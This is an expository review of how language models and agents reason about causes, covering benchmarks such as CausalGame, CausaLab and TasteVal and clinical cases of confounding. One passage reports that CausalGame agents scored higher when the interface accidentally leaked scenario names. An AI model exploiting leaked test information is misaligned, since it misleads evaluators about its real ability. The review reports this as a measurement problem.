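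Okumura's business scenarios did remove it, and the models then seldom questioned the causal claim until reminded to think about causes. Okumura calls this missing behaviour "causal caution", which means withholding a causal judgment that the evidence doesn't support, and distinguishes it from the causal reasoning that CLadder tests. The two can differ widely in the same model. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of Clarke and colleagues' questions correctly, but none of its 50 responses to Okumura's requests for a recommendation was cautious.

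Okumura suggests using one agent to propose an action and another to check the causal argument for it. The second agent would in effect always receive the reminder. The study didn't test this arrangement, and the second agent would be of little use if it objected to every correlation.

Okumura scored only what the advice mentioned, and Du and colleagues graded answers to a question that was already about causes, so neither study measured the model's decision. Researchers could test this directly with a case where the association and the effect favour different actions. They would give a model the same records twice, asking once for the effect of an action and once only what to do. If the model got the effect right but chose the action favoured by the association, it would have the causal knowledge without using it to decide.

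## Tests in which the agent must intervene

Letting an agent act is one way to find out what it does with causal knowledge. In the following tests, the agent chooses its own experiments, sees some of the results, and then must make a prediction or a decision. It can get evidence that no written question would give it, but it can also run the wrong experiments or stop too early.

### Which objects switch on the machine

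The simplest of these tests comes from research on children. Psychologists show a child a machine called a blicket detector, which lights up when certain objects are on it, and the child has to work out which objects those are. Any one of them is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires several at once. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children who explored the machine freely took about 12 actions on average under either rule.

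An AND rule takes more evidence to find than an OR rule. Suppose two of four objects matter. Under an OR rule, testing each object alone identifies the two, because only they switch the machine on. Under an AND rule, none of those four tests switches the machine on, and the answer could still be any of 11 combinations of two or more objects.

Language models began badly at this. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, recount that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not infer the causes from observations in 2022. Later models that chose their own tests found OR rules reliably but failed on AND rules, a bias that adults share. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, then compared six models with adults on a machine with four objects. To succeed, a participant had to name both the rule and exactly the right objects:

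| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally fall short of the top human performers on AND rules. But they define the top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5, now an old model, did better than the average adult.

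The study also tested what people gain from experimenting. Under the AND rule, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time. Adults who watched someone else's tests and results did so 45% of the time, although they saw the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded. Choosing a test therefore helped people only if they also saw its result. The models always chose their own tests, so the study doesn't show whether they benefit in the same way.

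Real systems can also change while an agent is studying them. Alderete and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigate a machine whose rule changed partway through. One group received a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the conclusion. Another group received the plan and monitors, which used a second model to look for warning signs, such as a rule that failed after working several times. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitors mainly kept agents from committing to the old rule.

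The monitors revealed part of the answer by alerting the agent that the rule appeared to have changed. Even so, the additions did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time, although the researchers had written monitors for both cases.

### A drone that is safer without its antenna

The blicket detector's rule is hidden, but its results are always accurate. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, also makes the evidence misleading. The agent designs a drone by setting the armour on seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. In most versions it can read an archive of earlier flights, which lists only drones that survived. It can then send out 200 test drones in up to ten batches. It learns how many survive, but sees damage only on the survivors. Finally, it submits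 a design and a report explaining it, and the game tests the design on 1,000 drones.

In the Antenna Trap scenario, a working antenna sends signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms can destroy the antenna, which makes the drone much harder to detect. Suppose storms destroy the antennas of 50 out of 100 drones, and 40 of those 50 survive, compared with 10 of the 50 whose antennas still work. Then 40 of the 50 survivors have a broken antenna. An engineer who saw only the survivors might decide that the antenna was their weakest part and add armour to it, even though losing the antenna had helped the drones survive.

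The MBZUAI-led paper *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) compares this to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts wanted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. In the game's archive, drones with more antenna armour also seem to survive better, which is a second false clue.

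The game's equations show what the armour really does. If a storm does d points of damage and the antenna has armour x, between 0 and 50, the antenna's remaining strength is

H = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d))

The enemy detects a drone with a working antenna with probability p + 0.75 × H/50, and one with a dead antenna with probability 0.3p, where p is a base rate. With d = 60 and p = 0.2, both chosen here for illustration, the results are:

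| Antenna armour | Strength left after the storm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 25 | 58% |
| 20 | 38 | 77% |
| 40 | 38 | 77% |

The best design has no antenna armour. But in this example, increasing the armour beyond about 14 makes no difference, so an agent that compared only 20 and 40 would find no effect and could miss the problem.

The project's website replays two real sessions. In one, the agent suspected that the archive was biased and flew the default design again. 40% of the drones survived, compared with 100% in the archive. The agent then removed the antenna armour, and 85% survived, while one drone in 20 was detected. Its final design had no antenna armour, and 926 of 1,000 drones survived.

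In the other session, Chen and colleagues show an agent that concluded from the archive that antenna armour protects the drone. It tried armour of 40, saw 60% of the drones survive, called this its best batch, and never tested anything below 20. Only 344 of its final 1,000 drones survived. This agent played a variant whose archive also contained a Simpson's paradox, so the two sessions are not a matched comparison.

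The second agent did intervene, but none of its experiments could have shown that it was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures the habit of running such tests on a version of the blicket task, by comparing how many of a model's tests are incompatible with its current guess and how many are compatible. This habit does more harm when batches are small. If 60% of 20 drones survive, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the best of several batches probably did well partly by luck.

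### How 30 models did

CausalGame has 14 scenarios: six versions of Antenna Trap, seven of Deployment Zone Trap, and one called Weather Noise. The versions differ in, for example, whether there is an archive and whether it is biased. Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, with three attempts at each scenario. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, kept 68.0% of its drones alive on average. The researchers put the best possible survival rate at 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Submitting the default design unchanged kept 49% of drones alive, and random designs kept 52% alive.

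The results by scenario are more informative than the average. CausalGame's *Leaderboard* lists 29 models, none of them newer than those in the paper, with slightly different scores:

| | Antenna Trap | Deployment Zone Trap | Weather Noise | All 14 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (highest average) | 88.7% | 62.8% | 20.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.7% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 69.1% |
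| GPT-5.5 High | 82.4% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (lowest average) | 51.2% | 52.6% | 18.1% | 49.5% |
| Needed to win | 75% | 75% | 55% | |
| Stated optimum | 82% | 80% | 78% | |

The stronger models mostly avoided the antenna trap. Some scored above its stated optimum of 82%, so that figure can't be the true maximum. The stronger models' averages fall below the winning level because of the other scenarios, which are difficult for different reasons.

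The game Deployment Zone Trap has a hidden confounder. MBZUAI traces the idea to William Farr, who found that fewer people died of cholera on higher ground in 1850s London and concluded that altitude protected them. The actual cause was contaminated water lower down. A drone's zone determines both its altitude, which the agent can see, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which the agent can't see at first. Interference makes drones fail, but low altitude appears to be the cause in the records, so the agent may waste its effort on the engine.

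Shielding and a signal filter protect the drone. Under the equations, an unprotected drone has a 75% chance of failure at an interference level of 0.6. With shielding of 25 and the filter, that chance is zero. According to CausalGame's *Documentation*, the filter is the only one of five optional modules that reduces interference, so in most versions the agent must also pick the right module.

Weather Noise instead tests agents under a change in weather, with storms on 70% of the test flights but only 30% of the final ones. Antenna armour helps in storms and hurts in clear weather. With antenna armour of 30, and ignoring a smaller effect of engine armour, a drone survives 98% of storms and 2% of clear flights. That design would survive 69% of the test flights but only 31% of the final ones. The models on the leaderboard scored between 16% and 31%, about what one would expect if they submitted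 whatever had worked best in testing. An agent could learn from its experiments that the armour's effect depends on the weather, but not that the weather would change.

### Whether the agents understood their designs

Three other models graded each report, and most of the marks were for identifying the mechanism and avoiding the trap. Only 5 to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning, so Chen and colleagues conclude that survival and understanding are "decoupled". In Antenna Trap, however, survival and understanding were related, since the average score for identifying the core mechanism rose from 0.05 among the worst designs to 0.42 among the best. The graders also agreed only moderately about causal reasoning, and a short report may leave out things the agent had worked out.

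The credit did predict performance in the final flights among sessions whose test batches had survival rates of 75 to 85%. Designs from agents that earned full causal credit did 3.0 points better in the final flights than in testing, while other designs did 4.5 points worse. An agent that knows why a design works is less likely to choose one that did well in testing by luck.

Chen and colleagues also looked for faults in the designs. In 9.7% of the Antenna Trap sessions, the agent tried antenna armour of 5 or less and then submitted 10 or more. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent reached 70% survival with armour of 5, then submitted a design with 10. The researchers also count it as a fault when an agent tries no more than two values for at least one part, as happened in 74.4% of sessions. This is less convincing, because an agent with seven parts and ten batches often should hold some parts fixed.

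The software around a model made a considerable difference. In one set-up, the model received all the available data at once and wrote code to submit a design. In another, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and using tools. Switching to ReAct raised GPT-5.5 High's survival rate by 9.4 points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's by 10.3. OpenCode, a full coding agent, beat ReAct with all five models tested, averaging 67.4% to ReAct's 60.5%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting, 67.8% at high and 65.4% at the highest.

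Removing the selection bias from the data raised survival by 8.7 points for agents and 7.2 for models that answered in a single turn. The researchers suggest that the bias hurts agents more because biased early data lead them to choose uninformative experiments, whose results then support the original mistake.

Some agents did much better when the game's interface accidentally revealed the internal names of scenarios, such as "antenna_trap", during development. Agents based on 13 models repeated these names in 20% to 62% of their reports. On those trials, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers had removed the names. The name identifies the part that causes the trouble but not what to do about it, so these agents must have been able to work out a good design once they had reason to distrust the obvious one.

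The models' scores on CausalGame correlated only weakly with their scores on other benchmarks. The correlation was below 0.35 for tests of coding, long tasks and difficult questions, and for several other tests. The strongest was 0.48, with a test of factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that CausalGame measures a separate ability. That may be true, but most of the models scored within about ten points of each other, and the standard deviation of each model's score was 4 to 10 points. Such noise would weaken the correlations even if the abilities were closely related.

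### Right predictions from a wrong mechanism

In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent studies crystals in a simulated laboratory. A hidden structural causal model links a crystal's properties to its frequency. The agent reads a few earlier measurements, changes the properties of one crystal to see what happens, and then predicts the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. It must also write down the causal graph and the equation for frequency, so the researchers can score the prediction and the mechanism separately.

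With six variables and only observations, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its F1 score for the arrows in the graph was 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80.

An agent can predict a crystal's frequency correctly and still be wrong about the causes. Suppose radiation raises temperature (temperature = 3 × radiation), which in turn raises frequency (frequency = 2 × temperature + 5). An agent that thinks temperature causes radiation can still predict every crystal's frequency from its temperature. But it would expect adjusting the radiation to have no effect on the frequency, when each extra unit of radiation actually raises the frequency by 6. CausaLab's final question gives the agent all the second crystal's other properties, so an agent with a good equation can answer it even if it is wrong about the causes.

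When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the results of well-chosen interventions instead of letting it choose its own, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The model seems to have used the results mainly to fit the equation for frequency.

Agents also stopped too early. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the allowed interventions unused, and the failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on problems with four variables rose from 48% to 60% when it checked its hypothesis against the data before answering. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proposes a stronger remedy. The model only answers questions about the effects of interventions, and a separate program uses Bayes' rule to choose the graph from those answers, so the choice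 can't be more reliable than the answers.

The data-analysis benchmark CausalDS gives more recent evidence, though its agents cannot run experiments. For some variables, its harder versions provide several noisy measurements and give true values for only a small part of the data. This harmed the agents' numerical estimates much more than their decisions about whether a question could be answered. GPT-6 Astra decided correctly most often on the harder exam but came fourth overall, because the intervals it gave for its estimates were often too narrow.

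Some agents were also inconsistent when Leban and colleagues repeated the same tasks ten times. On questions with a single right answer, GPT-6 Astra nearly always either succeeded consistently or failed consistently. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B solved almost as many of these questions as Astra in at least one of several attempts, but solved far fewer every time. A user who ran either of them only once could not tell whether it was a good run.

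### Better experiments than the experts

The most favourable results come from machine learning research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 AI processor.

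Twenty-four recruited experts also worked on the problems, with at least two on each. They used the same coding agent under the same limits, but had no AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

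The models were still worse at accounting for random variation between runs, which matters for causal conclusions. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually made a single change at a time.

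### How both results can be true

Part of the difference between the CausalGame and TasteVal results comes from the age of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in the CausalGame paper, but its multiplier on four TasteVal problems was only 0.14, so it was also a poor experimenter by the standard of TasteVal's experts. The published scores don't show how Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do at CausalGame.

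TasteVal and CausalGame also differ in the evidence they provide. A TasteVal researcher sets the training recipe and receives a score on data from the same source as the final test. Good and bad runs both get a score, with little noise. If a change raises the score by more than chance would, the researcher has good reason to keep it. In CausalGame, the archive leaves out the failures, the agent can't see some of the causes, and in some scenarios the final conditions differ from those in testing.

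Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much clear feedback matters by hiding the scoring method and validation data in four problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had kept their scores, so the comparison is also unfair to the models. But one would expect a fall of about half if much of the models' success depended on knowing immediately whether an experiment had worked.

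Familiarity with machine learning probably helps as well. People have written a great deal about how to train models, including records of what researchers tried, and Lampinen's agents showed that a model can learn to experiment from such records. When Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions, they found adjusted, combined and modified versions of known methods, but no component that was new to the literature, and the experts' submissions had none either. An agent can go a long way in machine learning by trying sensible known ideas efficiently, but in Antenna Trap the sensible idea, protecting the antenna, is wrong.

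An agent can do well at TasteVal by finding a recipe that works, without explaining why. That is enough for many jobs, but the explanation becomes important when conditions change, as they do in Weather Noise.

### What an experiment settles

An agent that can experiment can remove hidden confounding the way a randomised trial does. The gym question in CausalDS is unanswerable only because the agent can't decide who goes to the gym. If it could choose people at random and make sure they went, it could estimate the effect on sick days without knowing anything about their health.

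An agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from an intervention if it chooses when to intervene based on something that also affects the outcome. Suppose an agent tries a new server setting only at night, when it expects fewer failures, and keeps the old setting during the day. If it is right about the nights, the new setting will seem to reduce failures even if it does nothing. The agent's schedule has made time of day a confounder, which the agent could avoid by choosing the hours for each setting at random.

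Experiments also need to be large enough to detect the effect being tested. In Antenna Trap, removing the armour raised survival from 40% to 85%, a difference that is easy to detect with 20 drones per batch. An agent would need about 290 drones per design to distinguish reliably between survival rates of 70% and 80%, but it has only 200 in total. It is therefore better off using what it knows about drones to choose which large effects to look for.

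That knowledge can also lead it to overlook the right experiment, as happened with the agent that never tested light antenna armour. It helps to use at least one batch to test a design that should fail if the current explanation is correct. In a simulation, this means losing only a few simulated drones. The same kind of test on a company's live servers might cause an outage, so an agent may have good reason not to run the most informative experiment.

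## Clinical decisions

Doctors seldom run the most informative experiment, because outside a trial it would be unethical to withhold a drug from a sick patient just to see what happens. A language model agent that advises on treatment therefore has to rely on records of past care and on what people have written about them.

### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

Sicker patients usually receive stronger treatment. Confounding by indication occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the disease, also influences the outcome. Suppose an invented drug prevents one death in five among both severe and mild cases, and doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases but only 10% of the mild ones:

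| | Deaths on the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 4 of 100 (4%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| All patients | 324 of 900 (36%) | 145 of 1,100 (13%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who take it die almost three times as often as those who don't. As with the kidney stones, splitting the records by severity reveals the benefit, but only if they include how severe each case was.

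*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* reports a preliminary analysis of Finnish men in which those who took diuretics, which make the body shed water, died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of those who didn't. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less. If diuretics made the cancer worse, we would expect more harm from higher doses and longer use. It is more likely that doctors had prescribed them for complications in men who were already close to death. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem with insulin, which can seem to cause heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high.

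One remedy is to compare patients who have just started the drug with patients who have just started a different drug for the same condition. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends this along with several statistical corrections, but warns that routine records are often incomplete on severity, lifestyle and income.

### Predicting a patient's course

A model can forecast what will happen to a patient without knowing which treatment would help. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, distinguishes several tasks that are easy to confuse:

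- **Predicting risk** means estimating P(Y = 1 | X = x), the chance of an outcome such as a heart attack for a patient with characteristics x, under the care such patients usually get.
- **Choosing a treatment** means finding the treatment t that maximises E[U | do(T = t), X = x], where U measures how good the result is for the patient, including side effects.
- **Imitating doctors** means finding a policy π that minimises KL(π, π₀), its divergence from the doctors' own policy π₀.

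Training a model to imitate doctors' decisions doesn't take patients' outcomes into account. If doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels, a model can copy their decisions perfectly without learning whether statins prevent heart attacks. It can also make mistakes when the doctors had reasons that the records leave out.

Clinicians often use predicted risk as a proxy for the effect of a treatment. One rule recommends a statin when a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds a cut-off such as 10%. This works well if statins lower everyone's risk by the same proportion, but Weisenthal points out that their effect may vary, for example with age. Suppose a statin would lower one patient's risk from 12% to 11.4% and another's from 8% to 5.6%. The rule recommends a statin only for the first patient, although the second patient's risk would fall by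 four times as many percentage points.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the systems learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

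The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Without hospital care, they would have been in much greater danger. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that made the rule true. As with the brake light, testing on more records of the same kind couldn't have exposed the problem.

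The project's most accurate models, neural networks, scored 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (The score is the probability that the model rates a patient who died as riskier than one who survived.) The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have corrected that, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The team judged the networks too risky for patients and used logistic regression, whose weights a person can read and change.

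Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) had died. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, perhaps because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. Patients whose blood urea nobody had measured also appeared safer, presumably because doctors skip that test in people who look healthy. An agent would be wrong to conclude from this that skipping the test makes patients safer.

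An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model, but the records still can't show how many asthmatic patients would have died at home, because nearly all of them went to hospital. A current language model has probably learned from textbooks that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. That would help it with this case, but not with a pattern that nobody has yet noticed and explained.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

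The pneumonia models only predicted risk, but the AI Clinician (2018) recommended treatment. It suggested doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it by applying reinforcement learning to intensive care records, as they describe in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that a treatment policy like this could cut the death rate from around 13% to around 5%.

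That estimate came from a calculation on old records, not from patients whom doctors had treated on the system's advice, and other researchers criticised the evaluation. A common way of making such a calculation shows why it is fragile. If Z stands for everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, the value of a new policy π is

E[ U × π(T | Z) / π₀(T | Z) ]

averaged over patients whom doctors treated under their own policy π₀. Patients count for more if they received what the new policy would have recommended. In a long illness the ratios for successive decisions multiply. Suppose the new policy always recommends one definite dose, and doctors happen to agree with it half the time at each of ten decisions. Only one patient in 1,024 then received the recommended treatment throughout, so records of 10,000 patients contain about ten who count. Ten patients can't distinguish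 a death rate of 13% from one of 5%.

More records would reduce this problem, but Z could still be incomplete. If doctors gave less treatment to patients who looked well, and how patients looked wasn't recorded, a policy of giving less treatment will seem to save lives. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* explains that in intensive care, severity of illness alone can produce an association between a treatment and death. The estimated fall in deaths could therefore be partly due to doctors giving less treatment to healthier patients, rather than to any benefit of the policy.

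### Findings that trials overturned

Language models learn about treatments mainly from text, so they can pick up conclusions that observational studies supported and trials later rejected. For example, women who took hormone therapy after menopause had less heart disease in observational studies, but a large randomised trial found no such protection. A more informative test of how much confidence a model places in observational evidence would use a treatment whose trial came out after the model's training ended. Hormone therapy would be a poor test because so many people have written about the reversal.

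Existing tests only partly measure this. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. They asked eight models whether the evidence supported the treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three answers would do so a third of the time, so these figures show little except that the models didn't know the current verdicts. The outdated verdict was also most often "not enough information", which isn't really a spurious association. The paper also found that older reviews appeared more often than newer ones in the public training data of one of the models, because people had had longer to cite them.

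An agent could still avoid bad decisions if it knew which claims rest on weak evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for medical claims on a four-level scale. Among the models that gave usable grades, the median accuracy was 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The answer key makes this result weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The claims included 395 practices that trials had overturned, and the key gave these the grade they seemed to deserve before the reversal. A model that knew about the reversal and answered "very low" would have been marked wrong. Most of the other grades came from ranking trials against each other by their risk of bias, which nobody could judge from a one-sentence claim.

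*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the same studies that expert reviewers had used. Even the best models of the time reached different conclusions from the reviewers in at least 37% of cases, and they did not discount findings from studies with flawed designs. Such a model might give a confounded comparison of patient records the same weight as a good trial.

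Newer models do much better when somebody gives them the right conclusion. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, took 1,709 changes to medical guidelines and showed models both the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline. Another model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed:

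| | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Many of the incomplete answers left something out rather than repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers, and an instruction to prioritise the new evidence cut this to 4.3%. However, two clinicians examined 144 incomplete answers and found 61 of them clinically wrong.

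### A side effect mistaken for a disease

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, describe a failure that looks much more like acting on a correlation. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, a diuretic, to relieve the swelling. The furosemide was making her low potassium worse. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and lowered the furosemide dose, which worked.

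Kaul and Khurshid gave OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot that cites guidelines, the case of a woman taking the diuretic furosemide for swelling that another of her drugs was probably causing. It recommended more furosemide. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also failed to identify the other drug as the probable cause, and didn't suggest reducing the furosemide. Swelling in patients with heart failure usually means excess fluid, and doctors usually prescribe a diuretic for it. The advice fitted that pattern but not the likely cause in this patient.

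The error was demonstrated in a single case that the researchers picked to make a point, so it does not show how often such errors happen. The chatbots may also have been following guidelines, which seldom discuss side effects that build on each other, rather than a correlation they had learned themselves. The woman's doctor had already treated her, so the advice harmed nobody.

Kaul and Khurshid blame the models' training. The large medical models they surveyed had learned from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Only small models trained solely on health records had learned from treatments paired with the patients' outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid recommend training on many more real outcomes, from both observational databases and randomised experiments. But outcomes from ordinary records would introduce confounding by indication, and a model trained on them without correction could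 learn that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

### Trials in Kenyan clinics

Trials can show whether a language model helps patients even if no one knows how it reaches its advice. The largest test so far of general medical advice took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, type their notes into a computer. A tool called AI Consult sends the notes to a language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal with comments. The officer may ignore both the signal and the comments.

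*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures are based on judgments about the quality of care rather than measurements of patients' health.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without a decision support tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They followed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an emergency referral. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officers did not.

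After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), and the estimated odds were lower with the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. The result probably reversed because the share of patients seen with the tool varied between clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. The reversal resembles Simpson's paradox, which can appear by chance even in a randomised trial if there are few clinicians. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest benefit.

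The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate treatment plan in the notes when the officer had the tool (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his fast heartbeat, the officer listened to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. An association was enough for this alert, because a fast heartbeat can be a sign of heart disease whether or not it causes any, but causes matter more when the officer decides what to prescribe.

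### What these trials could detect

Random assignment prevented confounding by indication in the Kenyan trial, but the trial measured only the combined effect of all the tool's advice. If one visit in 200 led to a recommendation based on a spurious association, and one in ten of those recommendations caused a treatment failure, they would add half a failure per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, which is too wide a range to detect a harm that small.

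Expert review is better at finding individual bad recommendations. A panel rated 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The ratings don't show why the model gave that advice. The cause could have been a spurious association, a misread note or a missing fact. Reviewers would also miss a recommendation that was wrong but agreed with common practice. Researchers could catch such errors by randomly hiding one type of recommendation, such as advice to start a certain drug, and comparing patients' outcomes with and without it.

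Other trials have the same limitation or a greater one. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with it and 74% without. No patients received treatment, so the trial couldn't reveal harmful treatments. The same review includes a trial of an AI system that wasn't a language model. It read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about hospital patients at high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors got the warnings and 4.3% when they didn't. The system only predicted risk, and doctors decided what to do. Predictions can evidently save lives by directing doctors' attention to the right patients, which is why a false "low risk" for asthmatic patients would have been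 so dangerous.

These results also lag behind current models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that randomised trials of medical language models tested models with a median age of 21 months. The applications that leave the most to the model also had the least prior testing on patients.

No patient in the cases described here was harmed because a language model acted on a spurious association. The pneumonia networks never guided care, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events in the Kenyan trial to the tool. Such harm is still plausible, especially when an agent draws its own conclusions from a hospital's records.

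### Agents that study records themselves

Some agents now estimate treatment effects from existing patient records. The standard method is target trial emulation, in which researchers first write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, when treatment starts and which outcome counts. They then select and compare patients in the records as if they had run that trial. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026) uses agents to carry out such protocols on complicated clinical databases.

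Even careful emulations by people don't always match real trials. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reviews a project that compared 32 randomised trials with emulations of them and found a correlation of 0.82 between the results. The correlation was 0.93 where the emulation followed the trial's design closely and 0.53 where it didn't, although the researchers made this split after seeing the results. An agent might follow a protocol more consistently than a tired analyst, but it can't adjust for factors that nobody recorded, such as a severity score.

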